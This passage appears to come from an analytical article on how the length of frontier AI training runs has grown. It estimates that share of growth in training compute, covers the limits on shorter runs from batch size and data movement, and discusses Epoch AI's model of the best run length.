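|---|---|---|
| 2010–2014 | 27 | 3 days |
| 2015–2019 | 49 | 4 days |
| 2020–2022 | 68 | 14 days |
| 2023–July 2025 | 41 | 28 days |

A log-linear fit to all 185 models gives growth of 1.24x a year, in line with Emberson's rounded figure. Fitting the 2010s alone gives 1.18x, with a 90% interval of about 1.06x to 1.32x. Fitting the models published since 2020 gives 1.33x, with an interval of about 1.1x to 1.6x. These intervals come from the standard regression formula, not a bootstrap. They overlap, so the apparent speed-up could be chance, though the medians also suggest one. An estimate that starts in 2018 or 2020 covers mostly the faster period.

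The estimated growth rate can also depend on which models are included. Large models train for longer than small ones at almost any date, so a trend line fitted only to the largest models sits higher. It is steeper only if the gap in training time between those models and the rest widens.

There is good reason to expect the gap to widen, because the compute needed to rank among the largest models has risen several-fold a year and has become harder to reach in a short run. In 2019, Facebook's RoBERTa Large became one of the largest language models yet after five days of training. Reaching 10^25 FLOP, roughly the level of the largest models of 2024, would take 10,000 H100s about a month at 40% utilisation. A robotics model that trained for 14 hours could still count as notable in 2024, but it could not rank among the largest.

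Starting in 2018 adds to this effect. Google's BERT-Large, which trained for four days, and a translation model that trained for 1.2 days both came out that year and were among the ten largest models in Emberson's table at the time. Such short early runs make the trend line steeper.

Since 2020, however, the growth rate seems to have depended less on which models are included than on the period measured. Emberson's table contains 24 language models that were among its five largest by compute when they came out. Their training runs lengthened by 1.33x a year (90% interval: 1.13x to 1.58x), the same rate as for all notable models since 2020. The largest models trained for much longer than the others, but the gap did not clearly widen. Because this ranking leaves out models without a recorded training length, it includes a few that would not make Epoch AI's own top five.

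### Has growth continued since 2023?

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, took an estimated 95 days to train. If training times had grown 1.4x a year from there, a comparable run would have taken about 180 days by February 2025, when xAI released Grok 3. Epoch AI lists Grok 3's training time as 90 days. Even if xAI trained it for all of the roughly four months between the opening of its cluster and the end of pretraining, training times would have grown only 1.13x a year since GPT-4.

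The shortfall is larger if the comparison uses training dates. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022, and xAI finished pretraining Grok 3 around the start of 2025. If run length had grown 1.4x a year over that period, it would have risen from 95 days to more than 200.

The trend line through the 24 language models predicts a training run of 56 days for March 2023, when GPT-4 was released, and 97 days for February 2025, when Grok 3 was released. GPT-4's run was 1.7 times as long as predicted, while Grok 3's was slightly shorter than predicted. A projection that starts from GPT-4 therefore assumes that later runs would also be 1.7 times as long as the trend line predicts.

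The same 24 runs fit a sudden rise followed by a plateau at least as well as they fit steady growth. The typical run length (the geometric mean) was 34 days for the 14 models published before GPT-4 and 79 days for the ten from GPT-4 onwards. Two flat lines at those levels leave about 5% less unexplained variation than a single sloping line. That difference is too small to show which pattern is right, especially since GPT-4 is an obvious breakpoint only in hindsight.

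A better test is to fit separate trends to runs since 2020 and runs since 2023. If run lengths had levelled off, the trend since 2020 would show clear growth, but the trend since 2023 would be close to 1x, with an interval that excludes 1.4x. If growth had continued, the trend since 2023 would be close to 1.4x, with an interval that excludes 1x.

| Language models included | Runs | Growth a year | 90% interval |
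|---|---|---|---|
| Published since January 2020 | 24 | 1.33x | 1.1x–1.6x |
| Published since January 2023 | 11 | 1.31x | 0.7x–2.5x |
| GPT-4 and later | 10 | 0.96x | 0.5x–1.9x |

The known runs pass neither test. Growth since January 2023 looks almost the same as growth since 2020, but it disappears if the fit starts in March, which excludes just one more model. That model is LLaMA-65B, which Meta published in February 2023 with a calculated training length of 21 days, excluding stoppages. The intervals for both start dates include no growth as well as 1.4x.

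Estimates of other trends are also less certain over short periods. *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, a 2025 draft by Epoch AI, gives a 90% interval of 4.1x to 5.6x a year for growth in frontier training compute since 2020. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports that Epoch AI's interval for 2022 to 2024 alone was 1.5x to 11.8x, and notes that estimates for the largest recent runs are mostly informal.

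Data covering a longer period would improve the estimate as much as data on more models. The ten runs from GPT-4 onwards cover less than two years. Ten runs spread over four years, with the same scatter, would halve the margin of error on the slope, which would be just enough to distinguish growth of 1.4x from no growth.

A fit to the six models that used more than 10^25 FLOP shows training runs getting slightly shorter, at 0.95x a year. The 90% interval is 0.87x to 1.04x, which would rule out growth of 1.4x a year. But the interval is narrow only because the recorded lengths are so similar, and four of the six are estimates. The two models with better-documented runs, Nemotron-4 340B and Llama 3.1 405B, came out within six weeks of each other, so comparing them reveals almost nothing about a trend.

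A plateau is still the most likely explanation for the known runs at the largest scale. The limits on Grok 3's dates, which don't rely on estimates of its length, rule out six months of pretraining on its cluster. Meta and NVIDIA also published enough about their 2024 runs to rule out lengths close to the roughly 150 days that growth from GPT-4 would imply. But this evidence covers only a few companies and ends in early 2025.

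### Outliers and estimated lengths

Extreme values have little effect on the trend for notable models. The two longest of the 185 runs are OpenAI Five, at 296 days, and DreamerV3, at a doubtful 272 days. Leaving both out lowers the fitted growth rate only from 1.24x to 1.23x a year. OpenAI Five is near the middle of the period, where a single point has little effect on the slope, and DreamerV3 is one of many models from 2023.

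Outliers can distort a trend more when it covers only the largest models. Epoch AI excluded AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero from its estimate of growth in frontier training compute because including them made compute seem to grow faster before their release and slower afterwards. The two models used most of their compute to simulate games that produced training data.

No single model affects the growth estimate for the 24 language models that much. Leaving out any one of them gives a growth factor between 1.29 and 1.39. The lowest value comes from leaving out GPT-3, whose training time of 15 days is an estimate that assumes favourable conditions. In the smaller set of seven record-setting models, changing GPT-3's training time from 15 days to 30 lowers the growth factor from 1.41 to 1.32.

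The estimated lengths affect the growth rate more as a group. Without the five models that have them (GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Mistral Large and Grok 3), training length grows 1.23x a year across the remaining 19 language models. The 90% interval is 0.98x to 1.55x, so the better-documented runs are not quite enough to establish that the largest runs got longer. This is partly because the five models include most of the long runs from the end of the period. Removing them also gives smaller developers more weight in the sample.

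The number of runs behind Epoch AI's own estimate for the top five is also unclear. The published version used 38 models with known training times. The 2025 draft, which also gives growth of 1.4x a year, counted 42 top-five language models since 2020 but had both compute and training time for only 19. Epoch AI does not explain the difference in numbers, which could come from changes to the dataset or a different way of counting. An estimate based on 19 runs, with the scatter in the public table, would have an interval much wider than 1.3x to 1.5x.

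The draft's figures allow a rough check without fitting a line to the run lengths themselves. For the 19 models, Epoch AI calculated how much compute each cluster could have supplied in exactly one year. This rose by 3.2x a year, with a 90% interval of 2.3x to 4.3x, while actual training compute rose by 4.8x a year. If the two sets of models were otherwise alike, the difference would have to come from longer runs, which would have grown by 4.8 ÷ 3.2, or 1.5x a year. Given the interval on the 3.2x, that growth could be anywhere from about 1.1x to 2.1x a year.

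### Undisclosed runs

Missing data biases the trend only if the missing runs differ in length from the known ones by an amount that changes over time, which is plausible here. OpenAI, Google and Meta published the lengths of many of their early runs, whereas most of the known runs since early 2025 are from developers with smaller clusters. The known runs understate the growth if the largest companies now train for longer than these developers, and overstate it if those companies use their larger clusters to finish sooner.

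The apparent plateau could disappear if a few undisclosed runs were long. Adding two hypothetical 200-day runs, both published in mid-2025, to the ten known runs from GPT-4 onwards would raise the growth in run length from 0.96x to 1.4x a year. OpenAI and Anthropic alone released more than two large models in 2025 without giving training times. There is no evidence that any of these models took 200 days to train, but the known run lengths don't rule it out.

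Most known training lengths leave out post-training, so as reinforcement learning has grown, a trend fitted to them has also become a poorer guide to the total time needed to train a model. Pretraining could have levelled off at three months while the total kept rising.

### Later data

By early 2026, Epoch AI's dataset contained more training times for 2025 than the three in Emberson's table. *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) analysed a copy of the notable models data dated 12 February 2026 to estimate what a country would need to train its own advanced systems. It gives the minimum, mean and maximum training time for each year since 2010, and medians for the last three years. The table converts these figures from hours to days.

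| Year | Models | Minimum | Median | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 41 | 1 hour | 14 | 39 | 272 |
| 2024 | 12 | 14 hours | 26 | 37 | 104 |
| 2025 | 13 | 2 | 66 | 71 | 135 |

The median training time grew by a factor of 1.76 from 2023 to 2024 and 2.57 from 2024 to 2025. Clancy and Naugle use the later figure as their growth factor for training time. That figure is far above any of Epoch AI's estimates and comes from comparing 12 models with 13 others. At that rate, the typical run would lengthen from 66 days to more than 14 months in two years.

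The other columns do not show the same steady rise. From 2023 to 2024, the mean fell slightly and the maximum fell by more than half. The mean then nearly doubled. The 2023 maximum matches DreamerV3's entry. Removing that model lowers the 2023 mean from 39 days to 34, which turns the mean's fall into a small rise.

Changes in which models are included probably explain part of the growth in the median. Clancy and Naugle have 41 models for 2023 and Emberson's table has 28, probably because Clancy and Naugle kept fine-tuned models, which often have short recorded times. In Emberson's table, the median rose only from 27 days in 2023 to 30 in 2024. The number of models with known lengths also fell sharply after 2023, and losing small, short runs from the sample would raise the median even if no developer trained for longer.

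Clancy and Naugle chose notable models over Epoch AI's frontier group because the frontier group has at most ten models a year, many with missing fields. Their results therefore can't show whether the length of the largest runs has levelled off. But none of the 13 runs from 2025 took more than 135 days, well short of the 180 or more that growth of 1.4x a year from GPT-4 would imply.

The recorded times for models published since 2024 were also checked by calculating each one from the model's compute and hardware. The ratio of calculated to recorded time ranged from 0.69 to 1.76, with a median of 0.96. Errors of that size would add scatter to a trend but would not change its slope unless they grew or shrank over time. The check is circular for any model whose compute figure was calculated from its recorded time.

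Epoch AI has not published a newer growth rate for training time. Its *Trends in AI* page of current estimates, updated in November 2026, lists longer training as one of three sources of growth in training compute, along with more chips and better ones. The page gives a growth rate of 5x a year for compute since 2020, but none for training time.

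## How much of the growth in training compute came from longer runs?

On a logarithmic scale, longer runs account for between a fifth and a third of the growth in frontier training compute since about 2018. They account for only about an eighth of the growth among all notable models since 2010. Nearly all the rest came from using more chips and faster chips.

### Why the shares use logarithms

Training compute is a product of several factors, so the share of its growth attributed to longer runs depends on the order in which the factors are counted. Suppose a developer doubles its chips and trains for three times as long. Compute rises sixfold, from 100 units to 600. If the chips are counted first, they add 100 units and the longer run adds 400, or 80% of the increase. If the longer run is counted first, it adds 200 units, or 40% of the increase, and the chips add 300.

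Logarithms avoid this problem because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. The natural logs of 2 and 3 are 0.69 and 1.10, which add up to 1.79, the log of 6. The longer run's share is 1.10 ÷ 1.79, or 61%, whichever change comes first. In general:

share from longer runs = ln(growth in run length) ÷ ln(growth in compute)

When growth rates are constant, longer runs account for the same share of compute growth on a logarithmic scale over one year as over ten. This share differs from the fraction of final compute that would be missing if runs had stayed the same length. If run length grows 1.53x a year for five years, final compute is 8.4 times what it would have been with runs of constant length. Without the longer runs, 88% of it would therefore be missing, even if their share on the logarithmic scale is only a third.

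### About a third since 2018

Epoch AI fitted separate trends to the number of chips, peak chip speed and training time of models that ranked in the top ten by compute. The last two columns of the table show the growth rates as shares of the growth in training compute.

| Factor | Growth a year | 10th–90th percentile | Natural log | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x–1.91x | 0.525 | 41% |
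| Run length | 1.53x | 1.37x–1.71x | 0.425 | 33% |
| Chip speed | 1.41x | 1.36x–1.48x | 0.344 | 27% |

Longer runs' share of the growth in training compute is ln 1.53 ÷ (ln 1.41 + ln 1.69 + ln 1.53), or 33%, which Epoch AI rounds to a third. Varying the growth in run length across its range, with the other two factors held at their central values, gives shares from 27% to 38%.

The three growth rates multiply to 3.65x a year, but a direct fit to the models' training compute gives 4.17x. Epoch AI attributes the gap to missing data. For example, a model with a known number of chips but no known training time affects one trend and not the other. When the analysts multiplied the three figures for each model that had all of them and fitted a trend to the results, they got 4.27x a year. The difference from the direct estimate was not statistically significant. The two estimates are not fully independent,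 however, because Epoch AI's staff calculate some models' compute from their hardware and training time. If 4.17x is the correct total, run length's share is 30%.

The calculation also leaves out utilisation, for which the analysts had data on only 22 models. Utilisation in those models grew 1.1x a year, with a 90% interval of 1.0x to 1.2x. Including it would attribute about 7% of compute growth to utilisation and reduce run length's share to 31%.

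Changing the sample had modest effects. The results for the top five, top ten and top 15 models did not differ significantly, although the number of chips accounted for 48% of the growth in compute in the top five, compared with 40% in the top ten. Starting in 2017 instead of 2018 raised the growth in chip speed from 1.4x to 1.6x a year. If the trends in the number of chips and run length stayed the same, run length's share would be 30%.

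Longer runs account for a smaller share of compute growth in the largest language models since 2020. Epoch AI estimates that these models' compute grew 5x a year. Their training times grew about 1.4x a year, which puts the share at ln 1.4 ÷ ln 5, or about 21%. Compute grew faster in this group than in the top ten since 2018, while run length grew more slowly.

### About an eighth since 2010

Epoch AI estimates that, for notable models since 2010, run length grew by 1.2x a year and training compute by 4.4x. Longer runs therefore contributed 12% of the growth in compute on a log scale (ln 1.2 ÷ ln 4.4). The page with the compute estimate also gives 4.7x in its results table, but using that figure changes the share by less than a percentage point. Rounding in the run-length estimate matters more, because if the unrounded rate were 1.24x, the share would be 15%.

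The two trends are also based on different sets of models. The run-length trend uses 185 models and excludes fine-tuned ones, while the compute trend uses 428 and includes some fine-tuned models, such as OpenAI's InstructGPT.

The estimates of a third and an eighth can both be right because they cover different periods and models. The median run lengthened by only about a day over the 2010s while training compute grew enormously, so including that decade lowers the share of growth that came from longer runs.

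| From | To | Increase in compute | Increase in run length | Share from run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (2012) | T5-11B (2019) | 70,000x | 3.6x | 12% |
| T5-11B (2019) | GPT-4 (2023) | 640x | 4.8x | 24% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | Grok 3 (2025) | 17x | 0.95x | −2% |
| AlexNet (2012) | Grok 3 (2025) | 740 million x | 16x | 14% |

The share of compute growth that came from longer runs depends heavily on which two models are compared. It is 24% from T5-11B to GPT-4, but would be 38% starting instead from RoBERTa Large, which trained for only five days in 2019. The share from GPT-4 to Grok 3 is slightly negative because Grok 3's estimated run was five days shorter than GPT-4's.

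Epoch AI also cites longer runs as one reason the power needed for training has grown more slowly than compute. It lists a fourfold increase from longer runs, a 12-fold improvement in hardware efficiency over ten years, and an eightfold gain from less precise number formats. Compute growing at about 4x a year would rise a millionfold in a decade. If the fourfold increase in run length took the same ten years, its share of that growth would be 10% on a logarithmic scale, close to the estimate for notable models.

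### Evidence from supercomputers

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) used data on about 500 machines to study the growth in computing power available for training. The speed of the leading company-owned supercomputers grew by a factor of 3.0 a year between 2019 and early 2025. Speed here means each machine's peak speed in its fastest number format, from 32-bit down to 8-bit. Using fewer bits makes the arithmetic faster but less precise.

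The team then accounted for longer runs, citing growth of 1.4x a year in the training times of the ten largest models. Multiplying this by the 3.0x a year from faster supercomputers gives 4.2x a year. This matches an earlier Epoch AI study's estimate of how fast compute grew for the largest models between 2018 and 2024 (90% interval 3.6x to 4.9x). Measured in orders of magnitude, or powers of ten, longer runs added about 0.15 of the total 0.62 a year, which is 23% of the growth, and faster supercomputers added the other 77%.

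The supercomputer figure comes from a separate dataset, so it is a useful check on the trends in chip numbers and speed. It does not provide a new measurement of run length, because the 1.4x figure comes from Epoch AI's data on models.

Pilz and colleagues also estimated the computing speed each large training run needed. They divided the model's training compute by its training time and assumed 40% utilisation. The required speed grew 3.4x a year, slightly faster than the speed of the supercomputers, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.18). For models without a published training time, they predicted it from the trend in run length, so this comparison partly depends on that trend being right.

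The team found that the leading company-owned machines were consistently about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. That would mean developers had plenty of room to increase compute without training for longer. But Grok 3 seems to have come much closer to the limit. To finish in 90 days at 40% utilisation, it would have needed a machine with a peak speed of 1.1 × 10^20 FLOP per second, more than half the 16-bit speed that Pilz and colleagues list for xAI's Colossus even after its expansion to 200,000 chips.

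### If runs stop getting longer

If run length had stayed constant while the number and speed of chips grew at their rates since 2018, compute would grow by about 2.4x a year (1.41 × 1.69) instead of 3.65x. It would double about every ten months instead of about every six, and grow 77-fold over five years instead of about 640-fold.

Other estimates of compute and run length give a smaller slowdown. The table shows how fast compute would grow if runs stopped getting longer, calculated by dividing each growth rate for compute by the corresponding rate for run length.

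| Models and period | Compute growth a year | Run-length growth a year | Compute growth at constant length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top ten since 2018, product of separate trends | 3.65x | 1.53x | 2.4x |
| Top ten since 2018, compute fitted directly | 4.17x | 1.53x | 2.7x |
| Largest models, from Pilz and colleagues | 4.2x | 1.4x | 3.0x |
| Top five language models since 2020 | 5x | 1.4x | 3.6x |
| Notable models since 2010 | 4.4x | 1.2x | 3.7x |

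The 2.4x figure is probably too low for frontier models, because it comes from separate trends that together fall short of the measured growth in compute. Epoch AI's 2025 draft has a similar discrepancy. In its text, the computing power used for frontier runs grows 2.4x a year, but the fitted trend for runs of a fixed length is 3.2x.

The difference matters for long-range forecasts. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, continued growth of 5x a year would let developers train the largest models of 2030 with roughly 3,000 times as much compute as today's. Growth of 3.6x a year would give an increase of about 600 times over five years, and growth of 2.4x a year would give about 80 times.

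If training runs stopped getting longer, developers would have to increase the number of chips 2.6x a year, instead of 1.7x, to keep compute growing at 3.65x a year. Epoch AI suggests that they could do this by building clusters more quickly or spreading each run across several clusters. According to Epoch AI's draft, OpenAI and Google had already trained GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro across multiple clusters.

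The supply of chips limits how long this can continue. Epoch AI estimates that the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5x a year since 2024. A leading developer's compute can grow faster than that for some time if the developer takes a larger share of the supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025, including the compute used to serve its users. If OpenAI's compute grew 3.65x a year and the world total grew 2.5x, a 12% share would reach 100% in five to six years. Training runs could outgrow supply for longer if the company also moved chips from other work to training.

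### Has compute growth slowed since early 2025?

Even if run lengths levelled off after GPT-4, compute growth did not slow at first. Grok 3 came out 23 months after GPT-4 and used about 17 times as much compute in a run that was no longer, which is growth of 4.3x a year.

The evidence since then is mixed. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP, only 43% more than Grok 3. The list, which ends in September 2025, contains no larger model. Among the other big models of early 2025, GPT-4.5 is listed at 2.1 × 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI speculatively estimates 1.5 × 10^26 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.

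OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Each earlier generation of GPT had used about 100 times as much as the one before. If GPT-5 had continued that pattern, its pretraining would have required 10^27 FLOP, according to *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI publication Transformer.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the drop mainly to a change in how developers used their compute. Until about September 2024, most language models used around 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. With new reinforcement-learning methods, tripling post-training compute became at least as useful as tripling pretraining compute, and it cost far less. So OpenAI could improve on GPT-4.5 with a smaller model.

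Epoch AI's analysts argue that time was also a constraint. A larger pretraining run would have lasted several months and been followed by extensive post-training, which they think was too long while competitors were releasing better coding models. This would have discouraged OpenAI from a bigger run even if it had enough chips. OpenAI has not published how long GPT-5 or GPT-4.5 took to train, so it is unclear whether GPT-5's training was shorter.

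The best-performing models also need not be the ones trained with the most compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4's release, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its compute. Epoch AI still estimated that compute for the most compute-intensive models grew 5x a year. Its analysts expected compute growth to return to its earlier trend, though perhaps not for long.

More recent figures do not show whether compute growth has slowed. In November 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that compute had grown 5x a year since 2020, but a slow final year would have little effect on such a long trend. The same page puts the total increase at about 10,000-fold. That would take 5.7 years at 5x a year, so the estimate may not include many models from 2026.

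The available hardware would allow much larger runs of the same length. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or about 3.3x a year. By November 2026, the largest known site was Colossus 2, with capacity equivalent to about 1.5 million H100s. If a developer used all of it for 90 days at 40% utilisation, the run would reach about 4.6 × 10^27 FLOP, 13 times Grok 3's compute. A run that began there in November 2026 would end about 25 months after Grok 3's pretraining did, so training compute would have grown by roughly 3.4x a year.

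A single run is unlikely to get the whole site, however, since xAI trains several models there at once, according to Musk.

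## What keeps runs from being much shorter or much longer?

With enough chips, developers could train today's largest models in days or weeks instead of months, but few have that many to spare for one run. Very long runs are unattractive because a developer that starts later can use better chips and training methods. Epoch AI estimates that the best length is at most about nine months. The figure depends on how fast training methods are improving, and researchers disagree about that rate.

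### Limits on splitting up a run

Training steps run one after another, so a developer can shorten a run only by taking fewer steps or making each one faster. Larger batches reduce the number of steps. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*, Meta raised the batch size from 4 million tokens to 8 million after 252 million tokens of training, and to 16 million after 2.87 trillion. Training Llama 3.1 405B therefore took about 1.15 million steps of six to seven seconds each. With batches of 4 million tokens throughout, it would have needed 3.9 million steps.

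A larger batch gives a more accurate estimate of how to change the parameters, so each step can make more progress. Past the critical batch size, the estimate is already so accurate that extra text adds little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024), in *Data movement limits to frontier model training*, use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

progress per step = maximum progress ÷ (1 + critical batch size ÷ batch size)

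At the critical batch size, each step makes half the maximum progress. A batch four times as large raises that to 80%, so the run needs 37.5% fewer steps but uses 2.5 times as much compute.

The critical batch size rises as a model improves, so developers can use larger batches later in a run. It is also higher for larger training runs, but Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assume that it grows only with the sixth root of compute. On that assumption, if compute rises 100-fold, the batch can grow about 2.2-fold, while the amount of training text should grow tenfold. The run would then need 4.6 times as many steps, and each step would have to take less than a quarter as long for the run to finish in the same time.

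Developers make steps faster by dividing the work among more chips. They can give each group of chips a different part of the batch, split the calculations within a layer, or put different layers on different chips. In a mixture-of-experts model, they can also spread the experts across chips. These methods all require the chips to exchange data. As a cluster grows, each chip does less arithmetic per piece of data it moves, and eventually it spends much of its time waiting for data.

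Putting layers on different chips causes another kind of delay, because later layers must wait for the results of earlier ones. Developers reduce the wait by splitting the batch into microbatches that follow one another through the model. With 16 groups of chips and 16 microbatches, a simple schedule leaves each group idle 48% of the time. With 64 microbatches, the idle time falls to 19%, but the chips must read the model's parameters from memory more often. Newer schedules can remove nearly all the idle time if the chips have enough memory.

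Each training step takes some minimum time, no matter how many chips are used. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph measured a minimum of about 4.5 microseconds for one matrix multiplication, the main operation in training, on an A100. They allow 9 microseconds to include communication between chips. In their simplified model, each layer needs four multiplications in sequence, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. A model with 100 layers would therefore need at least 3.6 milliseconds per step. At that speed, Llama's 1.15 million steps would take a little over an hour.

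### How short could a run be?

No real cluster could come close to that speed, because moving data between chips becomes a problem much earlier. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month runs of different sizes to find the size at which utilisation falls below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For dense models on H100s, the limit is about 2 × 10^28 FLOP, or 40 times Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute. The table shows how this limit changes under other assumptions.

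| Assumption | Limit for a three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100s with existing networks | 2 × 10^28 |
| Delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10^29 |
| All chips connected at the speed now possible within a server | 4 × 10^29 |
| Both improvements | 5 × 10^31 |
| Existing hardware, but much faster growth in batch size | 3 × 10^33 |

The last row is based on a finding by DeepSeek's researchers that the best batch size grows with roughly the cube root of compute. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider that finding optimistic, partly because many of the models it is based on were trained on unusually large amounts of text for their size.

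A developer can go past the first limit by accepting lower utilisation. But with existing hardware and slow growth in batch size, a three-month run becomes impossible at about 2 × 10^31 FLOP, however many chips the developer has. Cost would probably stop developers sooner, since a run of 10^30 FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars at September 2024 rental prices for H100s.

A longer run raises these limits. In Erdil and Schneider-Joseph's formula, doubling a run's length quadruples the compute it can use efficiently, because twice as many steps can process twice as much text, which is enough to train a model twice as large. Extending a three-month run to six months would raise the first limit from 2 × 10^28 to 8 × 10^28 FLOP.

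The same formula gives a rough minimum training time for existing models. If utilisation stayed high, Llama 3.1 405B could have trained in about four days on 320,000 H100s, and Grok 3 in about 12 days on 745,000. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect their compute limits to be accurate within a factor of 10 to 100, so these times could be off by a factor of about 3 to 10. The estimates also don't account for hardware failures, which would be frequent on clusters of this size.

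The number of available chips limits developers more than the need to run training steps in sequence does. Getting more chips can take longer than the time they would save. Epoch AI estimates that buying tens of thousands of GPUs takes about half a year, and that building a data centre for hundreds of thousands usually takes one to two years. xAI built Colossus in 122 days. Even at that speed, a developer that waited for a second cluster to cut a 90-day run to 45 days would finish after 167 days instead of 90.

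Developers with more chips have also tended to train larger models instead of finishing sooner, as xAI did with Grok 3.

### The best length for a fixed deadline

In *The Longest Training Run* (2022), Epoch AI's researchers calculated when a developer with a fixed deadline should buy its chips and start training. Suppose that the computing speed a dollar buys grows at a continuous rate g. If the run starts at time S and ends at the deadline T, then:

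compute per dollar = H × e^(gS) × (T − S)

H is the speed that a dollar buys at time zero. The exponential term is the improvement in chips by the start date, and T − S is the length of the run. The derivative with respect to S is:

H × e^(gS) × (g × (T − S) − 1)

This is zero when T − S = 1/g, which gives the length that yields the most compute per dollar.

In the researchers' data, the value for money of chips improved at a rate of about 0.281 a year, doubling every 2.46 years. The best length for a run is therefore 1 ÷ 0.281, or 3.6 years. Delaying the start of a one-year run by a month would lose 8.3% of the training time, but the chips would be only 2.3% better. A ten-year run would lose only 0.8% of its time for the same improvement, so the delay would be worthwhile.

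Algorithms also improve, which reduces the compute needed to reach a given performance. Epoch AI's researchers estimated their rate of improvement at 0.541 a year. Adding this to the rate for chips gives 0.822, which reduces the best length to 1.2 years. Spending on training was growing even faster, at 1.03 a year. If a developer has to buy all its chips at the start, the benefit of waiting for a larger budget reduces the best length to 6.5 months.

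| What improves | Can the developer add chips during the run? | Best length |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | No | 3.6 years |
| Chips and budgets | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Chips and algorithms | No | 1.2 years |
| Chips and budgets | No | 9.1 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | Yes | 10.2 months |
| Chips, budgets and algorithms | No | 6.5 months |

Growing budgets make no difference in the second row because the developer can start now and spend new money on chips when it arrives. But the model assumes the developer keeps the same algorithm throughout the run. When budgets grow quickly, much of the compute comes from chips added late in the run. Starting later loses only the early work of the first chips, and the better algorithm then makes all the later compute more useful. When chips and algorithms are also improving, growing budgets therefore shorten the best length from 1.2 years to 10.2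 months, even if the developer can add chips during the run.

Epoch AI added the 10.2-month case in May 2026. The best length, L, is the solution to:

(1 + a/(b + g)) × g × L + ab/(b + g)² × (e^((b + g)L) − 1) = 1

Here a, b and g are the growth rates of algorithms, budgets and chips. The equation has no simple algebraic solution, but a computer can solve it numerically.

Epoch AI had already corrected two of the other cases, in September 2022 and June 2023. The second correction changed the estimate from about 2.5 months to 6.5 months. Parts of the article still use the old number, including a statement that runs should last less than three months if developers cannot upgrade their hardware. The three-month runs since 2022 are well below the corrected figure, though they would look too long by the old one.

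### Why the update gives nine months

In 2025, Epoch AI recalculated the best length with newer growth rates. It estimated that algorithms improve 3x a year and the value for money of chips 1.35x. The model uses continuous rates, which are the natural logarithms of these factors:

best length = 1 ÷ (ln 3 + ln 1.35) = 0.715 years, or 8.6 months

The confidence interval for the best run length is 6.1 to 14.2 months. Most of the uncertainty comes from how fast algorithms improve, which Epoch AI puts at 2x to 6x a year. If chips improve 1.35x a year, the best length is 12.1 months at 2x and 5.7 months at 6x. The range for chips, 1.25x to 1.47x a year, changes the result by only about a month.

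Epoch AI left growing budgets out of this calculation because developers can add chips during a run. But in its later equation, budget growth still matters if the algorithm is fixed at the start. With the 2025 rates for chips and algorithms and the 2022 rate for budgets, the equation gives about 6.6 months.

A run can miss the best length by a few months with little loss. If better algorithms are counted as extra compute, a six-month run gets 94% as much effective compute per dollar spent on chips as an 8.6-month run, and a three-month run gets 67%. Going from three months to 8.6 would increase effective compute by about half but tie up the chips for almost three times as long. Developers have good reason to stop earlier if they have other uses for their chips or if a competitor is about to release a model.

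### Do developers plan this way?

The evidence suggests that developers don't time their runs to benefit from better hardware. *Empirical Evidence Against The Longest Training Run*, written in 2023 by a student in a mentoring programme with Epoch AI's researchers, tested the model with data on 746 training runs, only 95 of which had enough information for most of the analysis. Developers who timed their runs this way should have used recent chips, but the average run used a chip that was 2.5 years old and provided about half as much compute per dollar as the best available.

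The model also implies that, among runs from the same year, longer ones should use worse chips because they started earlier. The student found no such pattern except in 2016, which had only four runs. One reason is that better chips come out only about every one to two years, so delaying a run that lasts a few months usually gives the developer the same chips and less time to use them. Members of EleutherAI also told the student that developers don't generally plan around future hardware and algorithms, because both are too hard to predict.

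The student was more than 95% confident that the model did not describe how developers had chosen run lengths, but still found most of its upper limits plausible. The longest run in the data took 180 days, which exceeded only the lowest limit in the essay, 5.4 months. That run was probably OpenAI Five, which had 180 days of active training spread over 296 calendar days. Epoch AI's corrected figure for the 5.4-month limit is 6.5 months, which is longer than OpenAI Five's active training but shorter than its calendar time.

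Epoch AI's researchers had anticipated part of this objection. They argued that the model of run length can be useful even if developers don't plan around the best length. Many developers start runs at different times, and the one that starts closest to the best date will release the AI model trained with the most compute. This argument is weak when developers have very different numbers of chips. A developer with three times as many chips as a rival, of the same type and with the same algorithms, will use more compute even if it trains for three months and the rival trains for 8.6 months.

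Jaime Sevilla, the head of Epoch AI, later replied to the essay, agreeing that developers consider other things, mainly how much the AI system is still improving and how much attention and market share they would lose by delaying. But he still expected an upper limit of about a year as long as hardware and algorithms keep improving at recent rates. If he is right, the run-length model is more useful for ruling out very long runs than for predicting typical ones.

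### Rented and reused chips

A developer that rents chips has less reason to train for a long time, because it can wait until shortly before its deadline and then rent many of the newest chips for a short run. Epoch AI's researchers accept that their model does not apply to rented chips if the run needs only a small share of the available supply.

This exception matters less for the largest runs. In its study of how long it takes to get more computing power, Epoch AI estimates that developers can quickly rent hundreds or a few thousand GPUs, enough for a run of roughly 10^24 FLOP. Beyond that scale, they increasingly buy chips or build data centres. Meta owned the chips it used for Llama 3, and xAI bought its own for Grok 3 after first trying to work with Oracle. GPT-4 may be different, since OpenAI trained it on a Microsoft cluster, but OpenAI could not have rented a cluster with 25,000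 A100s at a few days' notice.

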